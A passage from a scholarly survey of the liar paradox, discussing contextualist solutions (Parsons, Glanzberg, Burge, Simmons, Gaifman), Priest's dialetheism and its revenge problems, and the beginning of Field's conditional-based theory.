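- A sentence expresses at most one proposition in c.
- Whatever one has proved in c expresses a true proposition in c.

The argument runs as follows.

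1. Suppose that κ expresses a proposition *q* in c.
2. If *q* is true, then κ holds, so κ expresses no true proposition in c. But it expresses *q*. So *q* is not true.
3. If *q* is not true, then κ expresses no true proposition in c, since *q* is the only one it expresses. That is what κ says, so κ holds and *q* is true.
4. Lines 2 and 3 make the supposition contradictory. So κ expresses no proposition in c.
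5. So κ expresses no true proposition in c.
6. Line 5 is κ.
7. We have now proved κ, so it expresses a true proposition in c. This contradicts line 5.

Parsons and his followers replace line 7 with the claim that κ expresses a true proposition in a wider context d, which is consistent with line 5. They hold that the domain of "some" in "some proposition" changes between c and d. Speakers restrict words like "some", "every" and "nothing" to a domain that depends on context. For example, a person who says "There's nothing left in the fridge" is talking about food, not the shelves or the air. The domain of propositions in c contains nothing for κ to express, but the domain in d is larger, and κ expresses one of its new members.

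A speaker in d can use κ again, this time about the domain of d, and the same reasoning leads to a still wider context, and so on without end. Glanzberg's comparison with set theory suggested that a theory of truth needs a second notion of truth to say that λ is not true in the first sense. Contextualists have an unlimited number of such notions, all expressed by the word "true".

Glanzberg developed Parsons's proposal in papers of 2001 and 2004. In the second he modelled the contexts by repeating Kripke's construction. Rossi's *Bicontextualism* (2023) describes a simplified version that applies truth to sentences instead of propositions. Here "true₀" means "true in the initial context".

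1. Build Kripke's least fixed point for "true₀". The liar sentence λ₀, "λ₀ is not true₀", is in neither the extension nor the anti-extension.
2. Close off the result, so that everything outside the extension counts as not true₀. Now λ₀ holds, since it is not true₀, but it is still outside the extension.
3. Build a new fixed point for "true₁". Start this time from all the sentences that hold after step 2, and not from the empty set. These include λ₀, so λ₀ is true₁.
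4. Close off again and repeat for "true₂", "true₃" and so on.

| Sentence | Is it true₀? | Is it true₁? | Is it true₂? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow is white | yes | yes | yes |
| λ₀: λ₀ is not true₀ | no | yes | yes |
| λ₀ is true₁ | no | yes | yes |
| λ₁: λ₁ is not true₁ | no | no | yes |

Release holds at every level, while capture takes a speaker up a level, from A in one context to "A is true" in a wider one. A speaker who asserts λ can therefore call her own assertion true one level up, which she can never do in the closed-off version of Kripke's theory. Rossi counts this among the main attractions of contextualism, along with its explanation of why the paradoxical reasoning is so persuasive, which is that the reasoning is sound when interpreted correctly.

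Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy gave a similar account in *The Liar* (1987), in which every proposition is about a situation, a limited part of the world. Their liar proposition about a situation *s* is the proposition that its own falsity is one of the facts in *s*. This proposition is false, but the fact that it is false cannot belong to *s*. Adding that fact to *s* gives a larger situation, and the proposition about the larger situation that the original liar proposition is false is true.

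### Burge's indexed truth predicate

Tyler Burge's "Semantical Paradox" (1979) locates the change in the word "true" itself, which it treats as an indexical, like "I" or "now". The word's linguistic meaning stays the same, but the set of things it applies to varies with the context. When someone says "true", she means "true at *i*" for some level *i*, though she neither pronounces the index nor thinks about it.

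Let λ*ᵢ* be the sentence "λ*ᵢ* is not true at *i*". The usual reasoning shows that λ*ᵢ* is defective at *i*, and so not true at *i*. This is what λ*ᵢ* says, so λ*ᵢ* is true at a higher level *k*. The levels resemble Tarski's hierarchy, but Tarski assigned each level a separate language and banned liar sentences. Burge has one language with one word "true", in which λ is an ordinary sentence.

The formal theory depends on how far "true at *i*" covers sentences that contain it. In the strictest construction, the predicate covers only sentences in which every use of "true" has a lower index. Capture and release then hold for all these sentences, but "'Snow is white' is true at *i*" is itself never true at *i*. Burge also considered constructions that borrow Kripke's methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each indexed predicate can then apply to sentences containing it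 as freely as Kripke's predicate does, with capture and release restricted as in the closed-off model above.

Kripke objected that speakers usually don't know the level of the remarks they are discussing. Burge replied that the context sets the index. He modelled this on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of how hearers work out what a speaker means beyond her words. Hearers interpret a conversation so that it makes sense, and they give "true" an index that covers as much as it coherently can. Burge's rule of Verity favours indices that let the T-schema apply to as many sentences as possible. His rule of Justice forbids giving one speaker's sentence truth conditions at the expense of another's without a reason. A third rule keeps the index as low as these two allow.

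The case of Dean and Nixon illustrates Justice. Each says that everything the other says about Watergate is false. Nothing favours one man over the other, so both uses of "false" get the same index. If that index belongs to a Kripkean predicate, each remark can be about the other, and the facts settle who is right, as in Kripke's theory. This is impossible on the strict construction, where a remark can cover only remarks with lower indices.

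Suppose Ann writes the sentence on Parsons's blackboard without realizing that she is in room 101. Ben works through the liar reasoning and comments on her sentence, and Clara comments on his remark.

| Remark | With the index written in | Lowest level at which it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true | ... is not true₀ | 1 |
| Ben: Ann's sentence is not true | ... is not true₀ | 1 |
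| Clara: Ben is right, so Ann's sentence is true | ... is true₁ | 1 |

Without the indices, Clara contradicts Ben while claiming to agree with him. With them, she is right to agree. Ben's index has to be 0, because Ann's sentence is true₁ and "not true₁" would make his remark false. Clara's has to be 1, because "true₀" would make hers false. (The last column uses a Kripkean construction. In the strict one, Clara's remark is first true at level 2.)

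The indices in this example were chosen to make everyone right. Gaifman asked whether the Gricean process contributes anything substantial to Burge's theory, and the example supports his doubt. A hearer who applied Burge's rules would have to notice the paradox first and then choose indices that remove it. Ordinary hearers do something like this when they take "I'm going to the bank" to be about money and not rivers, but they already know that "bank" has two uses.

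### Singularities and tokens

In Burge's theory, Clara's use of "true" covers everything that Ann's does and more. Keith Simmons agrees that the two uses differ but denies that either is wider. In his singularity theory, every use of "true" applies to all sentences in the ordinary way except for a few singularities, on which that use breaks down. He took the idea from Gödel, who suggested that paradoxes are like division by zero. Division works for every other divisor, so the exception for zero doesn't require a hierarchy of division signs.

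Ann's sentence is a singularity of "true" as Ann uses it, but not as Clara uses it. If Clara writes "This sentence is not true" with her own use of the word, her sentence is a singularity of her use but not of Ann's. Each use therefore covers a sentence that the other excludes. Simmons treats denotation in the same way, so the third expression on the board in room 102 is a singularity of "denote" as it occurs in that expression, but not as we use it later.

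Simmons's view fits the ordinary use of "true" better than a hierarchy does, because people take the word to apply to whatever anyone says, regardless of level. A speaker who says "Everything the witness said is true" includes the witness's remarks about truth, unless they are paradoxical.

Gaifman assigned truth values to tokens, which are particular inscriptions or utterances, instead of sentence types. Suppose that two lines on a page read as follows:

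- Line 1: The sentence on line 1 is not true.
- Line 2: The sentence on line 1 is not true.

The two lines contain the same sentence, and "line 1" picks out the same thing in both. Evaluating the token on line 1 requires evaluating that same token, which is circular. Gaifman's procedure detects the circle and gives the token a gap. The token on line 2 is outside the circle, because nothing on line 1 depends on it. It is true, because the token on line 1 is indeed not true. Gaifman held that the second token expresses something altogether different from what the first expresses, if the first expresses anything. He recommended the same treatment for "know", "believe" and "necessary", which also give rise to paradoxes.

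Gaifman's account needs no hidden index, because the tokens differ in an obvious way: one of them refers to itself. The drawback is that a truth value no longer belongs to a sentence with a fixed meaning and reference. Logic normally allows us to repeat a premise and assume that its value stays the same, but Gaifman has to check which token we are using.

### Evidence from ordinary speech

Speakers don't notice an index in "true". Indexicals such as "I" and "now" are easy to recognize, since anyone can see that two people who say "I am cold" are talking about different people. Apart from the liar reasoning itself, no comparable pair of everyday remarks shows "true" changing what it applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the fact that an index would avoid the paradox is no evidence that English has one. Murzi and Rossi, who are contextualists themselves, reject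 Burge's version of contextualism for this reason.

张 and 张 (2022) respond in *论消解说谎者悖论的索引性路径* to the charge that Burge relied on naive intuition. They argue that "true" has different hidden epistemological meanings, which provide a theoretical basis for treating it as an indexical.

Parsons and Glanzberg are in a better position, since words like "every" and "nothing" plainly depend on context. But the fridge example supports them only up to a point. A person who says that there is nothing left in the fridge has restricted the domain, and she can easily remove the restriction by adding "apart from the shelves, of course". In the liar reasoning, nobody intended to leave any propositions out, and nobody can remove the restriction once and for all by speaking more carefully. Glanzberg himself calls this kind of context dependence extraordinary. The ordinary examples show that domains can vary,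 but contextualists also need the claim that every domain can grow. Glanzberg returns to the subject in "The Liar Paradox in Natural Languages", a chapter of the 2026 volume edited by Rossi.

The shift also differs from ordinary context dependence in how people assess what someone else said. If Lisa says "I am cold" and she is cold, a later listener has to agree that she spoke truly, even though "I" refers to him when he says it. But Ann's sentence, which she wrote once in one context, is not true when Ben assesses it and true when Clara does. Sagi (2016), in *Contextualism, Relativism and the Liar*, argues that this commits the theories of Simmons and Glanzberg to semantic relativism, on which the truth of some sentences depends on who is assessing them as well as on who used them. This is more controversial than the claim that "I" and "every" vary with the speaker. A contextualist might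 answer that Ben and Clara ascribe different properties to Ann's sentence, truth₀ and truth₁, and that it has truth₁ and lacks truth₀ regardless of who assesses it. But this answer is easiest to give for Burge's indexed predicates, which have the least support in ordinary speech.

Glanzberg's position may also require revising Robert Stalnaker's influential account of conversation, which treats a context as the information that the people in a conversation take for granted. *The Liar, Contextualism, and the Stalnakerian View of Context* (2019) argues that this account, as philosophers normally understand it, cannot accommodate Glanzberg's position, and proposes an amendment that would.

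### Where the context shifts, and why

In "Against Stepping Back" (2006), Christopher Gauker accepts that κ expresses no proposition in c, but argues that this does not allow us to step back into another context and judge κ true there. If we prove a sentence from premises that are true in a context, he holds, we may conclude at most that it expresses a proposition in that same context. For κ, this conclusion restores the contradiction, so Gauker thinks contextualism leaves the paradox unsolved.

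Glanzberg explains the shift by saying that a context includes a record of what is salient in a conversation. Line 4 of the argument is our first assertion, outside any supposition, about the relation of expressing a proposition. This makes the relation salient, which expands the domain of propositions. So the context changes between line 4, where κ expresses no proposition, and line 6, where we assert κ and express one.

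Murzi and Rossi reply that if the mention of expressing changes the context, it should do so at line 4 itself, just as "I" refers to a new speaker as soon as that speaker says it. But line 4 cannot be about the wider context d, because lines 2 and 3 refuted only a supposition about c. If the change instead comes at line 5, then line 5 is about d, so it is no longer κ, and line 6 does not follow from it. The contextualist would also have shown that κ expresses no true proposition in d, the opposite of what she wanted.

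They put the change between lines 6 and 7, where we pass from having proved κ to calling it true, and they support this with an analogy from arithmetic. Suppose a theory T contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Anyone who accepts T seems committed to its soundness, the principle that if T proves A, then A. Yet by Löb's theorem, T can prove an instance of this principle only if it proves A. Proving every instance requires a stronger theory T′, and proving the soundness of T′ requires a still stronger one.

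Murzi and Rossi give each context its own theory and apply the same idea.

1. Suppose that the theory for c proves A.
2. Then the theory for c also proves that it proves A. This is a standard fact about theories of arithmetic.
3. The theory for d contains the theory for c, and adds the principle that whatever the theory for c proves expresses a true proposition in d.
4. So the theory for d proves that A expresses a true proposition in d.

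If A is κ, this is the contextualist's replacement for line 7. The analogy explains why calling one's own conclusions true should take one beyond the theory in which one reached them, which Glanzberg's account of salience did not explain. It also has an odd result. Since the rule applies to every sentence one proves, calling "0 = 0" true changes the context, though nothing about that sentence seems to require it. They are sympathetic to exempting such sentences but leave this for future work.

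The analogy has a larger gap. The new principle at step 3 could have been that whatever the theory for c proves expresses a true proposition in c, rather than in d. The theory for d would then prove that κ expresses a true proposition in c, and the contradiction would return. Murzi and Rossi reject this version by appealing to a further rule, that if the theory for d proves a sentence that mentions no context beyond c, the theory for c already proves it. Given this rule, this version of the principle would belong to the theory for c, which by Löb's theorem would then prove everything.

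But arithmetic gives a counterexample to the analogous rule. T′ proves that T is consistent, which is a statement in T's own vocabulary, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T cannot prove it unless T is inconsistent. The same happens with contexts. If the theory for c proved 0 = 1, then by step 3 "0 = 1" would express a true proposition in d, and so 0 would equal 1. The theory for d therefore proves that the theory for c is consistent. By their further rule, the theory for c would prove this too, and so would be inconsistent. The rule is therefore incompatible with the principle it was meant to protect.

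A contextualist can do without the rule. Whoever asserts κ at line 6 is committed to its being true in some sense, and since the earlier lines have ruled out truth in c, that sense must be a new one. Gauker can still ask whether the speaker asserted anything at line 6. On Murzi and Rossi's account the speaker is still in c at that point, and κ expresses no proposition in c. They accept this result and say that the wider context makes up for it, since κ does express a proposition there. Their late shift preserves the proof. Glanzberg's earlier shift avoids Gauker's difficulty, because on his account κ already expresses a proposition when we assert it, but shifting early breaks the proof. Poppy Mankowitz's 2026 chapter "The Liar Paradox, Quantifiers, and Contexts", in the same volume as Glanzberg's, continues her work on what triggers the shift and how to model it.

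### "This sentence is not true in any context"

Let σ be the sentence "σ does not express a true proposition in any context". Charles Parsons called this the Superliar. If we reason about σ in c as we did about κ, we prove that σ does not express a true proposition in any context, which is σ itself. The contextualist then says that σ expresses a true proposition in a wider context d. But d is a context, so this appears to contradict σ.

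Matt Leonard argues that sentences containing "not true at any level" are a significant problem for Burge. Burge's answer was that his theory concerns the word "true", not the phrase "true at a level". English speakers use "true" with some index, and he did not think that any English sentence meant "not true at any level". This is hard to accept as it stands, because he wrote about levels in English and readers understood him.

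Parsons and Glanzberg reply more generally that "any context", like every other quantifier phrase, depends on context. In c it ranges over the contexts available in c, which do not include d. There σ means only that it expresses no true proposition in any of those contexts, which is correct, and in d it expresses a true proposition. The reply works only if no speaker can talk about absolutely all contexts. If one could, σ would be about d too, and there would be no wider context in which to call it true. Simmons cannot avoid this problem by doing without levels, since σ does not mention levels.

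In 1997 Cory Juhl tried to get around the reply with a sentence that sets its own limit on the contexts it covers. Suppose that contexts are ordered so that any collection of them has a first member. Juhl's sentence γ (gamma) is "γ does not express a true proposition in any context up to and including the first one in which it does". If there is a first context in which γ expresses a true proposition, γ is wrong about that context. If there is none, γ is right, and so it should express a true proposition in some context. Murzi and Rossi answer that finding the first such context requires searching through all contexts, so γ presupposes the same unrestricted generality as σ. If we restrict the search to the contexts available at the start, γ behaves like κ.

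The Superliar therefore adds nothing new if absolute generality is impossible. Russell's reasoning gives contextualists some reason to think that it is. For any domain that supposedly contains everything, the set of all things in it that are not members of themselves is not in the domain. Rossi traces this idea to the set theorist Ernst Zermelo, who interpreted set theory using an endless series of ever larger domains. Glanzberg accepts that absolute generality is impossible for quantifiers in general.

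Denying that we can ever talk about absolutely everything has a serious drawback. When a philosopher says that everything is identical to itself, she means absolutely everything, and no paradox follows if we take her at her word. On the contextualist view, she has talked only about the things in some limited domain. The same problem affects the contextualist's own theory. "Every use of 'true' leaves something out" is meant to cover all uses of "true", and "No domain contains everything" is meant to cover all domains. If these claims are restricted, they allow that some use of "true" outside the restriction leaves nothing out. A defender can treat them as schemas, to be asserted in each new context. But one cannot deny a schema or put it in the antecedent of a conditional, so she cannot explain what would follow if her theory were false. Terence Parsons's gap theorist had the same trouble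 with denial.

Rossi argues that contextualists can give up the general ban on quantifying over absolutely everything. In his theory, bicontextualism, the quantifiers of unproblematic sentences range over absolutely everything. These are the sentences that have a truth value in Kripke's least fixed point, such as "Everything is self-identical". All other sentences, including λ, get the contextualist treatment, with limited domains and a series of closed-off fixed points.

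The quantifiers of an ordinary model cannot range over absolutely everything, because the model's domain is a set and no set contains everything. Rossi adapts a method that Agustín Rayo and Gabriel Uzquiano developed for set theory. They use formulas of second-order logic to describe a model, since second-order logic can generalize about the things that satisfy a predicate without collecting them into a set. One such formula specifies which things the quantifiers range over, and these can be absolutely all things. Rossi carries out Kripke's construction on models of this kind.

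The result removes the strangest consequence of contextualism while keeping the treatment of λ, but Rossi's theory still restricts some harmless generalizations. "Every true sentence is true" has no truth value in Kripke's least fixed point, so the theory puts it in the second group and restricts its domain, although it looks as safe as the claim about self-identity.

The contextualist's claims about her own theory are another difficult case. In the languages Rossi defines, the index is part of the truth predicate, and each language contains predicates for its own level and the levels below it. A speaker can generalize about those lower levels, but no language has a predicate for truth at every level. Rossi can therefore say of these languages that the liar sentence of every level is true at the next, but nobody can say this in any of them.

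## Priest's dialetheism and the notion of being only true

Graham Priest thinks every consistent theory of truth ends up restricting what we can say. To keep truth consistent, contextualists deny that anyone can talk about all contexts at once, and Kripke leaves some of what we say about λ to a metalanguage. Priest would rather give up consistency. He accepts dialetheism, the view that some sentences are gluts. He holds that λ is both true and not true, and that the argument by cases for this conclusion contains no mistake.

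In a chapter of Priest, Beall and Armour-Garb's *The Law of Non-Contradiction* (2004), Stewart Shapiro reconstructs Priest's case against gaps roughly as follows.

1. A theorist who calls λ neither true nor false has a notion of being neither.
2. Anyone with that notion can form the sentence "This sentence is either false or neither true nor false". If this sentence is neither, then it is true.
3. To stay consistent, the theorist must say that there is no such sentence, or that it doesn't mean what it appears to mean.
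4. But we understand the sentence perfectly well.

Priest holds that the same thing happens whatever category a consistent theorist uses in place of "neither". He also has a more direct reason to accept the contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes truth to be the aim of assertion and argues that this supports both the T-schema and excluded middle. A language that obeys both can describe its own semantics without a metalanguage, but some of its contradictions are true.

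The case against gaps generalizes from the theories people have proposed so far, and a gap theorist can resist line 4 by arguing that the notion in question is model-relative or incoherent. If it counts against a theory that its defenders cannot express a notion they rely on, the same inability would also count against Priest's dialetheism.

### Which inferences LP gives up

Priest accepts the argument by cases up to its last step, explosion, which is invalid in his logic LP. If λ has the value ½ and "1 = 0" has the value 0, a speaker may assert both λ and "not λ" but not "1 = 0".

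Kripke's method extends this assignment to a whole language with its own truth predicate. If we start with any of his fixed points and put every sentence that had a gap into both the extension and the anti-extension of "true", then A and "A is true" still have the same value, λ has the value ½, and "1 = 0" still has the value 0. So someone who reasons in LP can accept capture, release and the liar contradiction without having to accept that 1 = 0.

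The same values also invalidate several common inferences. In the table, "if A then B" is the material conditional, which means "not A or B".

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | λ (½); not λ (½) | 1 = 0 (0) |
| From "A or B" and "not A" to B | λ or 1 = 0 (½); not λ (½) | 1 = 0 (0) |
| Modus ponens | if λ then 1 = 0 (½); λ (½) | 1 = 0 (0) |
| Modus tollens | if 0 = 0 then λ (½); not λ (½) | it is not the case that 0 = 0 (0) |
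| Joining two conditionals | if 0 = 0 then λ (½); if λ then 1 = 0 (½) | if 0 = 0 then 1 = 0 (0) |

Beall (2013), in *Free of Detachment*, says that a long-standing and very common objection rests on the loss of modus ponens, since theoretical work in every field seems to depend on that rule. Priest answers that these inferences go wrong only when a glut is involved, so we may use them wherever we have no reason to suspect one. LP supports part of this answer. In LP, "A or B" and "not A" do not entail B, but they do entail "B, or else A and not A". A detective who knows that the butler or the gardener did it, and that the butler didn't, can conclude that the gardener did it once she rules out that the butler both did it and didn't.

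But LP gives her nothing to assert that would rule that out. Asserting "It is not the case that the butler both did it and didn't" doesn't help, because every sentence of the form "not (A and not A)" is a logical truth in LP, so the corresponding sentence holds even for λ. And to infer the gardener's guilt from her assertion and the disjunction, she would still need the inference that LP gives up.

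### "This sentence is only false"

A dialetheist says that λ is both true and false, and that "1 + 1 = 3" is only false. Beall remarks that dialetheism is rational only if at least some sentences are only true, so the dialetheist needs a way to say which ones. The dialetheist can describe λ easily but has trouble describing ordinary sentences, whereas the gap theorist could not say what was wrong with λ.

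Priest replies that both notions are easy to express. "A is only false" means that A is false and not true, and "A is only true" means that A is true and not false. Let π be the sentence "π is only false". How much these definitions achieve depends on whether truth is transparent.

Suppose first that it is. Then "A is false" and "A is not true" are both equivalent to "not A", and therefore so is "A is only false". The table gives the values.

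| A | A is false | A is not true | A is only false | A is only true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Here "only" adds nothing. The sentence π is equivalent to its own negation, so it is another liar with value ½. The sentence λ, the standard example of a glut, is also both only true and only false, since both claims have value ½ and a dialetheist may assert them.

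Priest himself rejects transparency. He argues that whatever is not true is false, but tentatively denies the converse, so a false sentence need not be untrue. This helps with the simple liar, "This sentence is false". It is true and false, but Stewart Shapiro finds no way to derive that it is not true, so it need not count as only false. It does not help with λ, which is not true and therefore false, and so only false. For π the reasoning goes like this:

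1. π is true or not true, by excluded middle.
2. Suppose that π is true. By release, π is false and not true. So π is true, false and not true.
3. Suppose that π is not true. Then π is also false, by Priest's principle. So π is only false, which is what it says, and by capture π is true. Again it is true, false and not true.

So π is only false, and it is also true. This does not imply that 1 = 0, so the theory does not become trivial. But the word "only" was meant to exclude sentences that are also true, and it fails to do so. Stewart Shapiro shows that defining a non-glut directly does not help either. "A is not both true and not true" is a theorem for every A. "A is not both true and false" is more discriminating in Priest's theory, but every untrue sentence satisfies it, including λ.

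### Littmann and Simmons on complete evaluations

In another chapter of the same volume, Greg Littmann and Keith Simmons argue that Priest's definition misreads the word "only", which works like "nothing else". To say that a sentence is false only is to say that it lacks every other truth value, and a list of the values it has cannot convey that the list is complete.

Littmann and Simmons expect the dialetheist to insist that calling a sentence "only" true or "only" false can still fail to rule out the other value, so they also make the point without that word. The dialetheist gives some status to "1 + 1 = 3", whatever she calls it. Their example is the sentence "This sentence has the same status as '1 + 1 = 3'". If she says that this sentence is true as well as false, then it has the status of "1 + 1 = 3" and is nonetheless true. Littmann and Simmons cannot see how anyone could mean this.

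They then draw truth values as boxes, where a box contains every value that a sentence has. An ordinary falsehood gets a box with just an F, and λ gets a box with a T and an F. The sentence π has the values T and F, but it is also false only, so its box seems to need a T, an F and a smaller box containing an F. "This sentence is false and false only, and has no other value" seems to require yet another box. The series never ends, so "true", "false" and "both" do not exhaust the possibilities. Chartier (2011), in *Tarski's Threat to the T-Schema*, similarly concludes that LP remains open to revenge unless it has infinitely many truth values or its metatheory is radically revised.

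The endless series doesn't seem to me to be forced on the dialetheist. 

She can say that "π is only false" is itself a glut, and then π needs no values besides true and false. Their final example is harder to deal with. Let X be the sentence "The box with just an F in it is the complete and correct evaluation of X".

1. X is a liar sentence, so the dialetheist calls it true and false. Its complete evaluation therefore contains a T.
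2. Since X is true, what it says holds. Its complete evaluation is the box with just an F in it.
3. A sentence has one complete and correct evaluation. So the box with just an F in it is the same as a box that contains a T.

The dialetheist can reply that the two boxes are identical and also not identical. Littmann and Simmons foresee this reply and refuse to accept it, so they have not refuted her by her own standards. But the reply weakens her distinction between "1 + 1 = 3" and λ, because the difference between the boxes was supposed to be the difference between those sentences. The theory still treats the two sentences differently, since it implies that λ is true and does not imply that "1 + 1 = 3" is true. The second of these claims is about the theory, and it helps only if it rules out that the theory also implies that "1 + 1 = 3" is true.

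They also object that "λ is both true and false" is false by Priest's own account, because his theory also contains its negation. They compare this to a story about a village barber who shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves. Each sentence of the story makes sense, but the story as a whole doesn't if the barber is a villager. Priest can answer that we dismiss the story because no such barber exists, whereas λ clearly exists.

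### Contradictions, triviality and rejection

Priest allows that "only true" may behave inconsistently. He wrote in *In Contradiction* (1987) that his aim was "not to eliminate contradictions but to accommodate them", and he regards the results about π as more of what we should expect from self-reference.

Priest adds that his opponents are no better off. Beall (2013), in *Shrieking against gluts*, quotes him on this point and agrees. When a classical logician says that A is not true, her logic does not prevent her from accepting A as well. Accepting both would commit her to every sentence, which is a good reason not to accept A, but it is the only protection she has. In Beall's phrase, classical logicians rule out inconsistency only "up to triviality". This is right, but the classical logician gets that protection for every sentence simply by using "not", whereas the dialetheist has to get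 it some other way.

Priest's other device is rejection, which needs no special negation. Its main limitation is that it cannot occur inside a conditional, and an example from Stewart Shapiro shows why this matters. Karl makes a claim, and his dialetheist friend Seymore, who has not made up his mind, wonders what would follow if Karl were mistaken. Seymore can't begin with "If Karl's claim is not true", because for him that leaves open that the claim is also true. He can't reject the claim either, because he doesn't yet disagree with Karl. If he introduces a predicate "mistaken", he can form the sentence "It is a mistake to assert this sentence", and a dialetheist will have to say that asserting it is both correct and mistaken.

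Berto (2014), in *Absolute Contradiction, Dialetheism, and Revenge*, argues that Priest already understands a kind of exclusion stronger than his negation. Priest says that nobody can accept and reject the same sentence at once, any more than a person can both catch a bus and miss it. If this leaves open that somebody does both, rejecting a sentence doesn't rule anything out. Berto proposes to treat exclusion as a basic notion, which we learn from facts such as that a uniformly green thing is not also uniformly red, and to define an operator from it. He thinks that the operator escapes revenge, but concedes that there is still no rigorous proof that it avoids triviality.

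### Boolean negation

The critics seem to be asking for Boolean negation, on which "not A" holds exactly when A is not true at all. It maps LP's values 1 and ½ to 0, and 0 to 1. "A is only false" could then mean the Boolean negation of A. But Boolean negation is both exhaustive and exclusive, so by Beall's result, adding it to a language with capture, release and reasoning by cases makes the language trivial.

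Weaker additions can have the same effect. Suppose that every sentence is only true, only false or a glut, and that "A is only false" and "A is true" together imply everything. Consider π again.

1. If π is only true, then it is true, so by release it is only false, and everything follows.
2. If π is only false, then what it says holds, so by capture it is true, and everything follows.
3. If π is a glut, then it is true, and everything follows as in line 1.

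Rafael Ongaratto makes this objection to the logics of formal inconsistency, a family of paraconsistent logics with an operator for "it is consistent that", which restores classical reasoning for the sentences it applies to. He argues that "This sentence is only false" again leads to triviality in these logics.

Priest answers in "Boolean Negation and All That" (1990) that Boolean negation has no coherent meaning. A critic might explain the operator by saying that the Boolean negation of A is true if and only if A is not true. If "not" here is ordinary negation as Priest understands it, then λ, which is both true and not true, has a true Boolean negation, so the explanation does not prevent a sentence and its Boolean negation from both being true. If "not" is Boolean negation, the critic has assumed that we already understand the operator. The critic also cannot just lay down rules of inference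 for it, because rules do not always give a word a meaning. Arthur Prior showed this in 1960 with an invented connective, "tonk". One rule lets us infer "A tonk B" from A, and the other lets us infer B from "A tonk B", so together they let us infer anything from anything.

Critics charge that this begs the question by assuming that ordinary "not" allows gluts. Priest is right if he claims only that the critic has no neutral proof that Boolean negation makes sense, since her explanation of it works only if "not" already excludes truth. But he needs the stronger claim that Boolean negation makes no sense, and the best argument for that is Beall's result. That argument does beg the question against a classical logician, who keeps Boolean negation and restricts capture or release.

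The reply also weakens Priest's case against gaps. He faulted gap theorists for treating as inexpressible something that people plainly understand. Many people would say that a "not" that excludes truth is also plainly understood. If Priest may call that notion incoherent, a gap theorist may say the same of exclusion negation. Priest can point out that a gap theorist who asserts that λ is neither true nor false needs exclusion negation to state her view, but this objection does not apply to a paracomplete theorist who merely rejects λ.

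Priest also relies on exclusion when he defends his logic. He has proved, often in a classical metatheory, that most of his formal theories are non-trivial, meaning that some sentence, such as "1 = 0", is not a theorem. If that were compatible with the sentence also being a theorem, these proofs would not rule out triviality. He can answer that he has no reason to suspect gluts in this part of mathematics, but that is again a judgment that certain sentences are only true.

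### Exclusion with a conditional

Priest suggests that a dialetheist can rule A out by asserting "If A, then everything is true", since everyone agrees that triviality is unacceptable. To say that A is only true, she can assert "A, and if not A, then everything is true". The conditional must satisfy modus ponens, so it has to be stronger than the material one, and Priest's theory contains such a conditional.

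Beall objects that Priest's conditional is far too strong, because it requires a logical connection between its two parts. Berto's example is a dialetheist from Hartford, Connecticut, who wants to disagree with someone who thinks Hartford is in Rhode Island. That claim is false only as a matter of geography, and it does not logically imply that everything is true. Any weaker conditional with modus ponens runs into the Curry sentence *c*, which is "If *c* is true, then everything is true".

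1. If *c* were true, then by modus ponens everything would be true. So *c* cannot be a glut, and the dialetheist has to rule it out.
2. Her way of ruling it out is to assert "If *c* is true, then everything is true".
3. That is *c* itself. By capture *c* is true, and so is everything else.

Hartry Field, who raised this problem, noted that a weaker statement does work for *c*: "Either if *c* then everything is true, or if *c*, then if *c* then everything is true". The second half amounts to "If *c*, then *c*", which a dialetheist can assert. But this weaker form of exclusion has its own Curry sentence, which requires a still weaker form, and so on without end. Berto reports that Priest conceded the point and said he had no inclination to pursue this approach.

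Beall has tried two other approaches within his own glut theory. In *Spandrels of Truth* (2009), which keeps truth transparent, he held that the only fully general notion of being just true is truth itself, and added a limited "just true" operator that satisfies seven conditions. Rossberg (2013), in *Too Good to be "Just True"*, argues that an operator can meet all seven and still not express "just true". Berto describes a series of such operators, each covering more of the language than the one before, but none covering all of it. This series looks much like Tarski's hierarchy, which dialetheism was meant to make unnecessary.

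Beall's later proposal replaces the conditional with rules that belong to particular theories. He calls them shriek rules because logicians abbreviate "A and not A" as "A!", pronounced "A shriek". The shriek rule for "is prime", for example, lets us infer everything from the claim that some number both is and is not prime. A theory with a shriek rule for each of its predicates is either consistent or trivial, just like a classical theory. These rules come from our views about the subject matter, not from logic, so they avoid the excessive strength of Priest's conditional. Scharp argues in *Shrieking in the face of vengeance* that the strategy still fails.

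A dialetheist cannot adopt the shriek rule for "true", because λ both is true and is not true, so everything would follow. She has to proceed sentence by sentence, and here rules do better than conditionals. She can already infer everything from *c* by modus ponens, although she cannot assert the corresponding conditional. But adopting a rule is not the same as making a statement, so like rejection it cannot serve as a hypothesis. Suppose she instead states that the argument from A to "Everything is true" is valid, where "valid" covers all the rules she accepts. Let V be the sentence "The argument from V to 'Everything is true' is valid".

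1. Suppose that V is true. Then the argument from V to "Everything is true" is valid, and its premise is true, so everything is true.
2. Line 1 derives "Everything is true" from V alone, so the argument from V to "Everything is true" is valid.
3. Line 2 is V. So V is true, and by line 1 everything is.

Beall and Julien Murzi, who studied this version of Curry's paradox, suggest that one way out is to forbid using a supposition twice, as line 1 does with V. LP allows this, so a dialetheist who adopted their solution would have to give up a structural rule as well as explosion. In the later *There is no logical negation* (2016), Beall instead gives up excluded middle along with explosion, and allows gaps as well as gluts.

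## Field's theory and the hierarchy of determinate truth

The logics K3 and LP both lack a conditional that obeys modus ponens and makes "if A then A" hold for every sentence. Hartry Field adds one to Kripke's theory in *A revenge-immune solution to the semantic paradoxes* (2003) and, at greater length, in the book *Saving Truth from Paradox* (2008). With this conditional, every instance of the T-schema holds, including the one for λ. Field also uses it to define an operator D, read "determinately", and can truly say that λ is not determinately true. He claims that the theory escapes revenge, and most of his critics have focused on that claim.

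### A conditional with a history

Field's new conditional is written A → B. Adding it directly to Kripke's construction would destroy monotonicity, because the value of A → B can change from 1 to 0 when the value of A changes from ½ to 1. So Field holds the values of all conditionals fixed while he builds a Kripke fixed point, and only then revises them. Each stage of his construction contains a whole Kripke construction. Welch (2012) gives the rules in *Some Observations on Truth Hierarchies*.

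1. At stage 0, every conditional has the value ½. Build the least fixed point from there.
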